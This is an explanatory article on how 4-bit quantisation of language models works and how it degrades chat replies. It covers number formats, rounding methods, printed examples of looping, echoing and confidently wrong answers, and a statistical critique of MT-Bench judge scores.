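# How 4-bit quantisation changes what chat models say

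## What 4-bit quantisation is and how chat quality is scored

Quantisation stores a neural network's numbers in fewer bits by replacing them with a small set of allowed values and a scale. Language models normally keep each number in 16 bits. At 4 bits, each number is stored as one of only sixteen codes, and the model needs between a quarter and a third of the memory. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists the largest model at 706 GiB in 16 bits and 214 GiB in 4 bits. A 4-bit copy can keep nearly all of the original's benchmark accuracy and still write worse replies. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how a model writes, what rounding does to its numbers and what the usual tests measure.

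### How a chat model writes a reply

A chat model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill stage, it reads the whole prompt in one pass and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. In the decoding stage, the model runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the software picks an end marker. Each new token becomes input for all the tokens after it, so one different choice early in the reply can change the rest of it.

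A model's weights are the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards. Most of them are in large matrices, and most of the model's computation is multiplying these matrices by vectors of activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The model also keeps a key-value cache (KV cache), where each attention layer stores a "key" and a "value" vector for every token so far, so that the model can use them for later tokens without recomputing them.

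Li, Ning and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) that fewer bits help prefill and decoding in different ways. With few users at once, decoding is limited by how fast weights can be fetched from memory, so smaller weights make it faster. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model reads 62 GiB of weights at 16 bits for every decoding step. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so its gain comes from chips that multiply low-precision numbers directly. The cache takes up additional memory, which grows with the conversation. At its limit of 512K tokens, the 7B K2-Horizon model holds 72 GiB of cache and 17 GiB of weights, and the K2 Team's quantised releases do not compress the cache.

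### The formula, and one block worked through

The commonest scheme is uniform quantisation, in which the allowed values lie at equal distances. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, define it with a bit-width b, a scale s and a whole number z, the zero point:

q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

x̂ = s · (q − z)

Here x is the original number, q is the stored integer and x̂ is the value the model computes with. The clamp moves any value outside the range to the nearest end. The zero point z shifts the grid so that an exact zero stays zero. A simple way to choose s and z is to stretch the grid from the smallest number to the largest: s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1) and z = round(−min / s).

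4-bit codes run from 0 to 15. For a block of eight weights ranging from −0.60 to 0.90, the scale is therefore s = 1.50 / 15 = 0.10 and the zero point is z = 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | −0.60 | −0.33 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| x / s | −6.0 | −3.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Stored code q | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
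| Restored x̂ | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

No number has moved by more than 0.04. Rounding error cannot exceed half the scale, which is 0.05 here, as long as every number is within the grid's range. A smaller scale would round more finely but clip the 0.90, while a larger one would cover larger numbers but round more coarsely. Much of the skill in quantisation is in choosing a scale that balances rounding against clipping.

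The next choice is how many values share one scale. A scale can cover a whole matrix, one output channel, or a group of consecutive values. Scales for 4-bit weights usually cover groups. Li and colleagues used groups of 128 values for the LLaMA2 and Mistral families and 64 for Falcon. Smaller groups let each scale fit the local range of values more closely, but they require storing more scales. A scale of B_s bits shared by G values adds B_s / G bits to each value.

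### W4A16, W4A4 and the trouble with activations

Quantised models are labelled with W for weights and A for activations, each followed by its bit-width. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and many papers shorten it to W4. W4A4 means both are 4-bit, and KV4 means a 4-bit key-value cache. In a W4A16 model, the software converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers just before each multiplication, so quantisation reduces only the memory used and the data fetched. W4A4 lets the chip multiply 4-bit numbers together, which gives larger speed-ups but usually does more damage.

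Outliers cause the damage. If 14.40 replaces the 0.90 in the block above, the range becomes 15.0, the scale 1.0 and the zero point 1. The outlier comes back as 14, which is tolerable, but −0.60 comes back as −1 and the six numbers between them all come back as 0.

Activations contain many more outliers than weights do. Li and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of a number's distance from the mean in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and rare extreme values raise it sharply. They report kurtosis above 1,000 for activations and about 10 for weights. Averaged over layers, the figures are 1,167 and 4.9 for LLaMA2-7B, and 4,945 and 5.2 for the older OPT-66B. The outliers are also spread unevenly across layer types. In LLaMA2-7B, the inputs to down projection layers reach a kurtosis of about 154,000, while the inputs to two neighbouring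 types stay near 15.

Activations are also harder to scale in practice. Weights are fixed, so an engineer can spend hours choosing their scales. Activations change with every text, so their scales must be calculated quickly as the model runs or guessed from sample text. Integer hardware also makes it awkward to split activations into small groups, and a token's whole activation vector, thousands of numbers long, usually gets a single scale. One outlier then makes the rounding coarser for every other number in that vector.

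The loss in quality depends heavily on the set-up. With one scale per token and plain rounding, Li and colleagues saw LLaMA2-70B's accuracy fall from 79% to 0.04% at W4A4 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. At W4, most of their models lost less than 2%. Giving each block of 32 values its own scale reduces the loss. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) converted LLaMA-7B to a 4-bit block format without any correction. Its perplexity (an error measure defined below, lower being better) rose from 9.5 to 11.1 with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, and to 27.2 with both at 4 bits.

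The gap is much narrower in a recent large model. The K2 Team compared three copies of its 375B model that had the same 4-bit weights and differed only in their activations. On the mean of three benchmarks, the copy with 4-bit activations (W4A4) scored 0.74 points lower than the original, the 8-bit one scored 0.07 lower and the 16-bit one scored 0.75 higher. The team concludes that the loss comes from rounding activations. This is plausible, and the same ordering holds on two harder knowledge tests, but every figure comes from a single run, and the 16-bit copy's gain suggests that the noise is about as large as the effect. Still, we can't judge W4A4 in 2026 from a result on a 2023 model with one scale per token.

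### The 4-bit floating-point formats

The sixteen codes need not represent evenly spaced values. The 4-bit floating-point type FP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa, so it is also called E2M1. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The steps are small near zero, where most weights and activations lie, and larger further out. This range is far too narrow on its own, so FP4 is always used with a scale, and the two widely used formats differ mainly in that scale.

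MXFP4 belongs to the Microscaling (MX) family, an open standard that AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm developed together. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (2023) defines the standard. In MXFP4, 32 FP4 values share one 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two (E8M0, with eight exponent bits and no mantissa). MXFP4 therefore uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value. Version 1.1.0 of the standard, from October 2026, keeps this definition, according to *MXCode* (2026). *MXCode* also uses "MXFP4" as a collective name that includes NVIDIA's format.

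NVFP4 is NVIDIA's variant for its Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes a format in which only 16 values share a scale. The scale is an 8-bit floating-point number with three mantissa bits (E4M3), so it can take values between the powers of two. It covers a smaller range, so NVFP4 adds a second scale, one 32-bit number for the whole tensor, to compensate. The format uses 4.5 bits per value.

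The block from the table shows the benefit of the finer scale. Suppose 0.90 is the largest value in its block. The conversion rule that Darvish Rouhani and colleagues give for MXFP4 then sets the scale to 0.125. Dividing 0.48 by that scale gives 3.84, which rounds to 4 and comes back as 0.50. Dividing 0.90 gives 7.2, which is beyond the end of the grid, so it is clamped and comes back as 0.75. This is a known defect of the standard rule, and fixes exist. An E4M3 scale can be 0.15625, and 0.90 then comes back as about 0.94.

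Small blocks also solve much of the outlier problem by themselves, because an extreme value can reduce the precision of only the 15 or 31 other values in its block. *AMXFP4* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that activation kurtosis nearly vanishes within groups of 32, but also that the values in a small group often lie mostly on one side of zero, which wastes half of a symmetric grid.

### Methods for choosing the rounding

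A format fixes which values exist. It leaves open how to get a model's numbers onto them, and several methods compete for that job.

Round-to-nearest (RTN) only rounds each number to the closest allowed value. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and rounds each layer's weights step by step, adjusting the weights not yet rounded to keep the layer's output close to the original. AWQ uses sample text to find the input channels with large activations, then scales up the weights on those channels before rounding so that they lose less precision. SmoothQuant is designed for W4A4 and similar 8-bit schemes. It divides the activation channels that contain outliers by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged and moves part of the outlier problem into the weights. On LLaMA2-70B, it raised the LAMBADA score from 0.04% to 38%, still less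 than half the original score.

Rotation methods multiply activations by an orthogonal matrix and the weights by its inverse. This leaves the product unchanged but spreads a spike in one channel over many. QuaRot uses a random Hadamard matrix, while SpinQuant learns its rotation. These methods were developed for integer grids and long groups, and their effect on the newer formats is mixed. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with plain rounding, rotation improves MXFP4 but hurts NVFP4.

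All of these are forms of post-training quantisation. They take a finished model and need at most a little sample text and some hours of computing. Quantisation-aware training instead continues the training with rounding switched on, so that the weights adjust to values where rounding does less harm. It takes far more computing and usually recovers more accuracy. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues report results for the image classifier ResNet-50, whose accuracy was 77.4% in full precision. With weights and activations in MXFP4, its accuracy was 42.4% after direct conversion, 70.0% after a post-training method with sample data, and 74.9% after a few epochs of quantisation-aware training.

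### Where 4-bit models run in 2026

Four-bit copies are now a routine part of a model release. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X chips multiply MXFP4 numbers natively. The K2-Horizon release includes 4-bit copies for most types of machine that people run such models on. Servers with Blackwell chips can use NVFP4 copies of the 375B and 32B models. Personal computers can use 4-bit GGUF files of every model except the largest. GGUF is the format used by the llama.cpp program and by applications such as Ollama and LM Studio. Apple machines can use 4-bit MLX copies of four models, and the 36B one generates about 60 tokens a second on a Mac Studio.

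A model labelled "4-bit" may still store some of its weights at higher precision. In the 375B model, only the routed experts, sub-networks that each process some of the tokens, were reduced to 4 bits, though they hold 97% of the parameters. The MLX copy of the 36B model keeps its attention layers at 8 bits. The loss of accuracy also varies widely, and is greatest in models small enough for a phone or a cheap laptop. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the common GGUF variant Q4_K_M scored 85.4% against the 32B original's 84.7%, a difference that is probably noise. The 7B model lost 2.1 points, the 3.7B model 6.9 and the 0.9B model 5.3.

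### Accuracy and perplexity

Those averages are accuracies, the share of benchmark questions answered correctly, and they include several tests in which the model writes out its working. Many quantisation papers rely instead on multiple-choice questions, which can be scored in two ways. In the first, the model writes an answer and a program extracts it. In the second, the model writes nothing. Li and colleagues illustrate the second with a sentence from the Winogrande test, in which Joel has helped to open a preschool for Eric because one of them, whose name is left blank, is very good with kids. The software fills the blank first with "Joel" and then with "Eric", measures the probability the model assigns to each complete sentence, and counts the more probable one as the answer.

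The same goes for perplexity. The tester feeds the model a fixed reference text, often Wikipedia articles, and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Quantising the 36B K2-Horizon model to 4 bits with MLX raised its perplexity from 11.37 to 11.51, or 1.2%. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and the result is repeatable and sensitive to small changes. But the model predicts each token from the reference text before it, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. When a model writes its own text, a mistake stays in the text and influences everything after it. Accuracy and perplexity are also averages, so some researchers add the KL divergence from the baseline's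 probabilities or a count of the answers that flip.

### MT-Bench

Most work on quantised chat models scores conversation with MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had noticed that standard benchmarks barely measured what users liked about chat models. In their results, which involved no quantisation, the base LLaMA-13B scored higher than a smaller model with a little training on good conversations on the knowledge test MMLU (47.0 against 37.3), but lower on MT-Bench (2.61 against 5.95 out of 10).

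The test has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, STEM and humanities. Every question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. For example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A strong language model, GPT-4 in the original work, acts as judge. In single grading, it gives each reply a mark out of 10, and the overall score is the mean of all 160 marks. In pairwise comparison, it compares two models' conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a win counts only if the same model wins both times.

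The answers are also judged in reverse order because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. When GPT-4 was shown two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and the other judges did worse. Judges can also mistake length for quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the same list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. This bias matters for any study of models that repeat themselves. On mathematics, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference solution.

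With these precautions, the judge does about as well as a person. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But GPT-4's agreement with the experts dropped from close to 100% when one model was far better to about 70% when the two were close. This makes it less reliable for judging quantisation, because a 4-bit copy is usually close to its baseline. Single grading can also miss small differences between two models. Each category score is the mean of only twenty marks, so it falls by half a point if two replies each drop by five points.

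## What the damaged replies look like

A low mark from a judge doesn't show what is wrong with a reply, so several research teams have printed replies from quantised models, usually next to the 16-bit baseline's answer to the same question. Some replies repeat whole sentences, while others repeat single words or symbols or string them together at random. Some repeat the user's request instead of answering it, some run on in fluent English without helping, and some state a falsehood with no sign of doubt. The failures overlap, and one answer about building a bridge, described below, combines four of them.

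### How the failures change as the bits fall

Li and colleagues read MT-Bench conversations from thirteen chat models that they had quantised by plain rounding. The replies got worse in stages:

| Setting | Typical reply |
|---|---|
| W4A8 | Much like the baseline's |
| W3 or KV3 | Mostly meaningful, with some repeated sentences and some that are grammatical but empty |
| W2 or KV2 | The same few tokens over and over, or tokens in no order at all |
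| W4A4 | Nothing meaningful, from any model, on any question |

Most of the printed examples come from Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023. At W3 it can still write MT-Bench's travel post about Hawaii. When told to rewrite the post with every sentence starting with A, it restates the instruction and then lists airlines, one per line, in the form "Airlines: United". After ten lines it repeats only "Airlines: Hawaiian". Every line in the list begins with A, so the reply keeps some trace of the request, but the list contains none of the travel post.

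At W2, the same model answers the first Hawaii prompt with scattered capital letters, dashes, slashes and broken dates, almost none of it repeated. On a question about rolling two dice, it repeats a few tokens endlessly. Li and colleagues say this kind of repetition comes before randomness as replies get worse, but both examples come from one model at one bit-width. There is much better evidence for the step from repeated sentences at 3 bits to broken language at 2 bits.

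A broken reply can still earn a point on a benchmark. Li and colleagues asked a copy of LLaMA2-13B with 2-bit weights whether people who aren't T-Mobile customers can use the company's Tuesdays app. The model wrote a few fragments and then "4.The" hundreds of times. The scoring program searched for a yes or a no, found "No" among the fragments, and marked the answer correct.

Li and colleagues also list "meaningless symbols" as a failure at 3 bits, but their evidence is weak. Their example is a Hawaii post by Mixtral-8x7B that is good apart from some raw character codes. These are the standard codes for a dash and the letter ā, and they appear where those characters belong. Falcon's post has a similar code in place of an apostrophe, which Li and colleagues don't count as a fault. The software that saved the text probably produced these codes. In another example, from ChatGLM3-6B with a 2-bit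 cache, the codes spell the Chinese word for "correspond", which fits the English sentence around it. The model handles both languages and seems to have switched for one word.

Two studies find a similar order in newer models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) compares quantised copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 220 prompts. The judge rated replies from a copy with 4-bit weights as equivalent to the original's. At 3 bits, 23% of replies were repetitive, meaning that more than a tenth of their eight-token sequences were repeats. Under the same 3-bit method, only 1% of a Qwen model's replies were repetitive, so the effect depended heavily on the model. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemma model at roughly 2 bits hit the 4,096-token limit on 56.6% of answers in one test, while other versions did so on at most 10%. A reply can be long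 without looping, but the study also had to shorten runs of repeated strings in some answers before its judges could read them.

Quantising both weights and activations to 4 bits (W4A4) doesn't always destroy a model's language. Li and colleagues used a single scale for each token's activations, whereas Lee and colleagues, in their AMXFP4 paper, used a separate scale for every 32 values. With the separate scales, Llama-2-Chat-7B, one of the models both groups tested, wrote fluent English. The kind of failure depends on the size of the rounding errors, which the number of bits only partly determines.

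### Fluent replies that do not help

The fluent replies in the AMXFP4 paper are often still bad. One MT-Bench question concerns the city of Vega, which wants to build a 1.8-kilometre bridge in an area with a history of strong earthquakes. The 16-bit baseline recommends earthquake-resistant materials, a site away from fault lines and deep foundations. The 4-bit copy's reply opens with a line about being glad that the user is interested in building a bridge. Its first numbered point repeats the user's own question, asking what the best approach would be. The next points, about volcanoes, tectonic plates and geological hotspots, are nearly identical, and nearly all end with the assurance that the activity is no concern for the bridge. One says that Vega is prone to earthquakes and dismisses them in the same sentence. The numbering reaches ten, then restarts at one.

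The paper's text calls this copy MXFP4, but the figure labels it MXFP4-PoT, for "power of two". Its block scales are powers of two, as in the standard format, while the paper's plain "MXFP4" uses a finer floating-point scale. The copy still differs slightly from the standard format. Its perplexities match those of a variant in which the team rounded the scale's exponent to the nearest whole number, whereas the standard rule always rounds down and so clips large values. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 11.2 with the standard rule and 7.8 with the variant, so a strictly standard copy might have done worse. On the other hand, the team also quantised the multiplications inside attention, which many W4A4 set-ups leave at higher precision, and this copy had the lowest MT-Bench score of the 4-bit versions they compared.

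Empty replies also occur when only the weights are at 4 bits. In *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*, an overlapping team, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), studied Mi:dm-7B, a Korean and English chat model from the telecoms company KT. They asked it to explain the circle of fifths. The baseline described a musical diagram that relates the octave, the fifth and the fourth. The W4A16 copy made with AWQ described a picture of the relationship "between the intervals of the circle of fifths" and said the circle of fifths is a circle divided into 360 degrees. This reply uses the term to define itself and adds only a fact about circles. The baseline's answer is also poor, because it doesn't mention that the diagram arranges the twelve keys in steps of a fifth, but a reader would at least learn from it that the diagram has to do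 with intervals.

In another example, the models are asked which personality traits a job in social media marketing requires. The baseline names each trait, adds a colon and explains it. The 4-bit copy, made by round-to-nearest, starts a new line where the baseline has its first colon, then lists traits without explaining them. From the tenth item onwards, every entry is "Adaptability". Repetition can also be milder. In a list of safety rules for cyclists, the same model at 4 bits begins all five rules with "Always".

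These Mi:dm copies are quantised more coarsely than most 4-bit models people download. The team gave each channel of weights a single scale, rather than one per smaller group, to make the effects of quantisation easier to see.

In *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (2026), a case study on Nigeria, people rated a model's replies at several precisions. They found that the 4-bit copy's replies were sometimes disjointed and often answered only part of the prompt or left out key details. The 5-bit and 8-bit copies gave more coherent and more complete replies.

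### Echoes

An echo is easy to miss because it stays on topic. In one Korean test, the prompt tells Mi:dm-7B to play a doctor who considers a patient's age, habits and medical history, and to begin by helping to diagnose a case of severe abdominal discomfort. The baseline offers to help and lists what a doctor should look at first. The round-to-nearest copy repeats these instructions to the user before describing an imaginary patient, a woman in her late twenties. The AWQ copy goes straight to an imaginary patient, a man in his forties with diabetes and high blood pressure. The fault in the round-to-nearest reply is the repeated instructions, since inventing a patient is a reasonable response to a prompt that mentions no actual one.

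In the AMXFP4 paper, Llama-2-Chat-7B gives a shorter reply that repeats the question, this time after a long text. The question asks which basketball player in a certain hall of fame released music through a company called Rendezvous Music, and the supplied passages name Wayman Tisdale. The baseline answers with his name. The MXFP4-PoT copy replies that the basketball player elected to the hall of fame released music through Rendezvous, which is true and grammatical but leaves out the name.

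Echoes can also distort automatic scoring. *QuantiBias* tests whether models continue a biased opening, and it counts an answer as an echo if it repeats that opening and adds fewer than 60 letters. The study classes echoes separately because a grader would otherwise count the prompt's words as the model's opinion and overstate the bias of the low-precision copies.

### Confident errors

Some damaged replies look normal, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't spot the error from the wording. One MT-Bench question is what position a runner holds after overtaking the second person in a race. The reply from the 16-bit Llama-2-Chat-7B correctly places the runner second and the other person third. The reply from the MXFP4-PoT copy places the runner "in the lead position" and the other person second.

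Li and colleagues sorted the mistakes that quantisation caused in LLaMA2-70B on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, at settings where the model was damaged but still working. About half were faulty logic and about a fifth were slips in arithmetic. In the rest, the model miscopied its own earlier working or overlooked a condition. Mixtral-8x7B with a 3-bit cache overlooked a condition in a problem that asks for the total weight of two people. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The model's steps are tidy and its final addition is right, but it drops the "four times", so it gives Alex 123 pounds and reports a total of 248. The baseline gives the correct total of 623.

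Errors of this kind matter more when a program acts on the output. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measures how often models include nonexistent software packages in the commands they write. On one set of tasks, a 0.5-billion-parameter model already did this 53.58% of the time at full precision, and quantising it to 4 bits raised the rate to 98.78%. Quantising the same model to 8 bits had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 40.60% to 43.04% on a different set of tasks.

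### What a printed reply can prove

A pair of replies to the same prompt shows that a failure exists and what form it takes. The AMXFP4 experiments used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token. This removes chance, so when the baseline answers the race question correctly and the 4-bit copy does not, the difference in precision is almost certainly the cause. Greedy decoding also makes loops more likely than the random sampling many chat services use, but the 3-bit Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition even with sampling.

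A few pairs can't show how often a failure happens. Researchers pick examples to make a point, and both papers by Lee and colleagues propose a remedy that produces the good answer in most of the comparisons they print. Their preference-alignment paper also includes awkward cases. In one, the 16-bit Mi:dm-7B and a quantised copy both get the race question wrong, and one of them makes the same mistake as the 4-bit Llama. In another, the task is to count three words in a passage about the Amazon. The baseline only repeats the heading that the user asked for, and the judge gives it 1 out of 10. The AWQ copy gives counts and gets 8, though all three counts are wrong. For example, it counts "Amazon" five times, but the word appears seven times.

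The 16-bit baselines repeat themselves too. When Lee and colleagues asked for four headlines about bio-energy, the 16-bit model's second and fourth differed only in punctuation, and the judge gave the set full marks. Recent models also do this. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes how Gemma 4 models, asked for long factual lists, either repeat a short phrase until they reach the length limit or keep numbering while the entries converge on one answer. This closely resembles the list that ended in "Adaptability", but the study treats it as a fault of the models themselves and reduces it by editing a few of their weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) prints a reply in which Qwen3.5-9B repeats one sentence for more than 370 subjects, checking whether to mention that it can write stories, then poems, then dragons, and so on.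 Quantisation can even reduce repetition. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) found that a 1B model ended 34.15% of its longest-reasoning answers in repeated phrases at 16 bits, and 12.2 percentage points fewer at 8 bits. A loop is therefore evidence against quantisation only if the same model doesn't produce it at 16 bits.

Most of the printed examples come from models released in 2023, and the newer ones at 4 bits come mainly from small models. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) prints a looping reply from Qwen3-1.7B with 4-bit integers, on a prompt from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The study also checked all 450 replies for repeated three-word sequences and found a significant increase in incoherent replies at 4 bits, so the printed loop is not an isolated case for this model. But results on harmful requests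 to a 1.7B model are weak evidence of how a model twenty times its size would answer ordinary questions.

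## Judge scores by category and by turn

A judge's marks for a whole test can show how much quality a model loses overall and in which kinds of task, which a few printed replies cannot. Published scores for 4-bit models range from total collapse to no measurable loss, mostly because teams quantised their models differently. Finer differences, such as how much more one category loses than another, are often too small to distinguish from chance.

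### Collapse at W4A4, small losses at W4

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the MT-Bench replies of thirteen chat models from 1 to 10. For mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, the judge also received a reference answer. These are the results for the two larger Llama-2 chat models:

| Model and turn | 16-bit | W8 | W4 | W4A8 | W4A4 | W4A4 with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, first turn | 5.72 | 5.95 | 5.74 | 5.88 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
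| 13B, second turn | 5.05 | 5.31 | 4.65 | 4.97 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| 70B, first turn | 6.26 | 6.49 | 5.91 | 6.11 | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| 70B, second turn | 5.99 | 5.83 | 5.55 | 5.86 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

A model averages 1.00 only if the judge gives every reply the lowest possible mark. Eleven of the thirteen models averaged 1.00 on both turns at W4A4, and the other two (StableLM-Zephyr-3B and Mamba-2.8B) scored slightly higher on first turns only. SmoothQuant restored some meaningful replies. Its best result was with Mixtral-8x7B, which scored 3.66 on first turns, less than half of its original 7.89. These copies used one activation scale per token, so their low scores are weak evidence of how the block formats perform.

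With only the weights at 4 bits (W4), the losses are a few tenths of a point. The 70B Llama-2 model lost more than 0.3 points. The 13B model lost that much only on second turns, and its average over both turns fell by 0.19, although Li and colleagues write that W4 lowers both models' scores by more than 0.3. Across all thirteen models, eight lost and five gained, and the average change was a loss of 0.09.

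Li and colleagues still recommend 8-bit weights at every model size for dialogue, the only one of the five task groups they tested where they do so. Their criterion is a loss below 2%, or about 0.12 points on a score of 6, but MT-Bench can't measure a difference that small. Scores for their models with 8-bit weights changed by 0.13 points on average, in no consistent direction.

### Gains and losses inside an average

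Li and colleagues give scores by turn, and Janghwan Lee and colleagues give them by category for Mi:dm-7B. That model's average fell from 4.09 at 16 bits to 3.55 with round-to-nearest and 3.74 with AWQ, so AWQ seems to recover about a third of the loss. But the AWQ copy scored lower than the round-to-nearest copy in roleplay, coding and humanities. In humanities, the baseline scored 6.26, the round-to-nearest copy 5.75 and the AWQ copy 5.00. AWQ's higher average comes mostly from writing and extraction.

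*Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study by a different team, ran MT-Bench on twelve chat models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. It quantised each model's weights to 4 bits, once with GPTQ and once with AWQ. The average score can hide large changes in individual categories. With AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.95 points in mathematics, 0.82 in extraction and 0.60 in writing, and gained 1.45 in reasoning and 1.17 in STEM. Its overall score, the average of the eight categories, rose by 0.05.

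The next table compares the two studies. The figures are changes from the 16-bit baseline, and the last two columns are averages over the twelve models.

| Category | Mi:dm-7B, RTN | Mi:dm-7B, AWQ | Twelve models, GPTQ | Twelve models, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −1.69 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Roleplay | −0.08 | −0.61 | −0.42 | +0.01 |
| Reasoning | −0.31 | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.39 |
| Mathematics | −0.26 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
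| Coding | +0.45 | +0.05 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Extraction | −1.07 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| STEM | −0.85 | −0.56 | −0.20 | +0.07 |
| Humanities | −0.51 | −1.26 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Overall | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

In the larger study, Jemin Lee and colleagues conclude that quantisation does most harm in coding and STEM and raises reasoning by about a point. Their full results support the claim about coding, where scores fell in 20 of the 24 quantised copies, but not the claim about STEM, which lost an average of 0.06 points across all 24, the smallest loss of any category. The paper's discussion centres on a chart of three models, and among those only the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a large STEM loss, of one point. Reasoning rose by an average of 0.27 points across all 24 copies. Only four gained close to a point or more, all of them copies of models with 8 billion parameters or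 fewer.

### What ten questions can show

With only ten questions per category, chance alone can move a category score a long way. To see how far, take the difference between the quantised copy's mark and the baseline's on each question, averaged over the two turns. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% interval for the category's average change is then

± 2.26 × 2 / √10 ≈ ± 1.4 points,

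where 2.26 is the usual multiplier for a sample of ten. For all 80 questions together, the interval is about ± 0.44.

The 2-point spread per question is an assumption, but Li and colleagues' scores suggest it is about right. If their models' overall changes were due to chance, the spread per question would be the standard deviation of those changes multiplied by √80, which is about 1.4 points for 8-bit weights and 2.0 for 4-bit weights.

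By this standard, only one of the sixteen category changes for Mi:dm-7B, the loss of 1.69 in writing with round-to-nearest, is clearly more than noise. The AWQ copy's largest change, its fall in humanities, is inside the interval. Even if quantisation had no effect, the worst-hit of the eight categories would lose about 0.9 points on average. The overall loss with round-to-nearest (0.54) is just outside its interval, and the overall loss with AWQ (0.35) is inside. Narrowing a category's interval to half a point either way would take more than 60 questions.

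Pooling the models makes it easier to tell real changes from chance. Across the twelve models in the larger study, with each model's two copies averaged, coding scores changed by −0.48 ± 0.21, humanities by −0.30 ± 0.21 and reasoning by +0.27 ± 0.33. The drop in coding is hard to attribute to chance, but the gain in reasoning could be due to chance. All twelve models answered the same ten coding questions, though, so the result is more certain for those questions than for coding in general.

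Humanities is the best candidate for a pattern that holds in both studies, because its scores fell in all four columns of the table. But seven of the twelve baselines in the larger study already scored 9.85 or more in humanities, so almost any change had to be downwards. Writing and mathematics scores also fell in all four columns, but mostly by amounts too small to count. Coding scores can't show whether a pattern holds in both studies, because Mi:dm-7B scored 1.11 in coding before quantisation and could hardly score lower. This evidence doesn't support ranking the categories by how much 4-bit weights harm them.

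Janghwan Lee and colleagues also used FLASK, in which GPT-4 scores replies to about 1,700 prompts on twelve skills, each out of 5. With AWQ, Mi:dm-7B lost most in completeness (2.86 to 2.52), efficiency (2.33 to 2.04) and metacognition, which is awareness of one's own limits (2.89 to 2.63). Readability fell only from 4.08 to 3.96, and correctness hardly changed. These scores fit the printed replies from the same model, which read well but leave things out.

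### When the judge is wrong

Jemin Lee and colleagues also read the replies and GPT-4's verdicts themselves, which few teams do. In coding, they found that GPT-4 often took marks off for too few examples or comments, so part of the coding loss may come from presentation. In reasoning, the quantised models often gave shorter answers than the originals, and GPT-4 tended to score short answers higher.

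One riddle describes a red house on the left, a greenhouse on the right and a heated pink place in front, then asks where the White House is. The 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B answered Washington, but added that the red house was probably the White House itself. It got 6 for this and 2 for its follow-up. The AWQ copy answered Washington without the speculation and got 10 for both turns. The GPTQ copy also answered Washington, then repeated a passage about the neighbours of various monuments eleven times. It got 1 for each turn, and in this case the low scores were justified.

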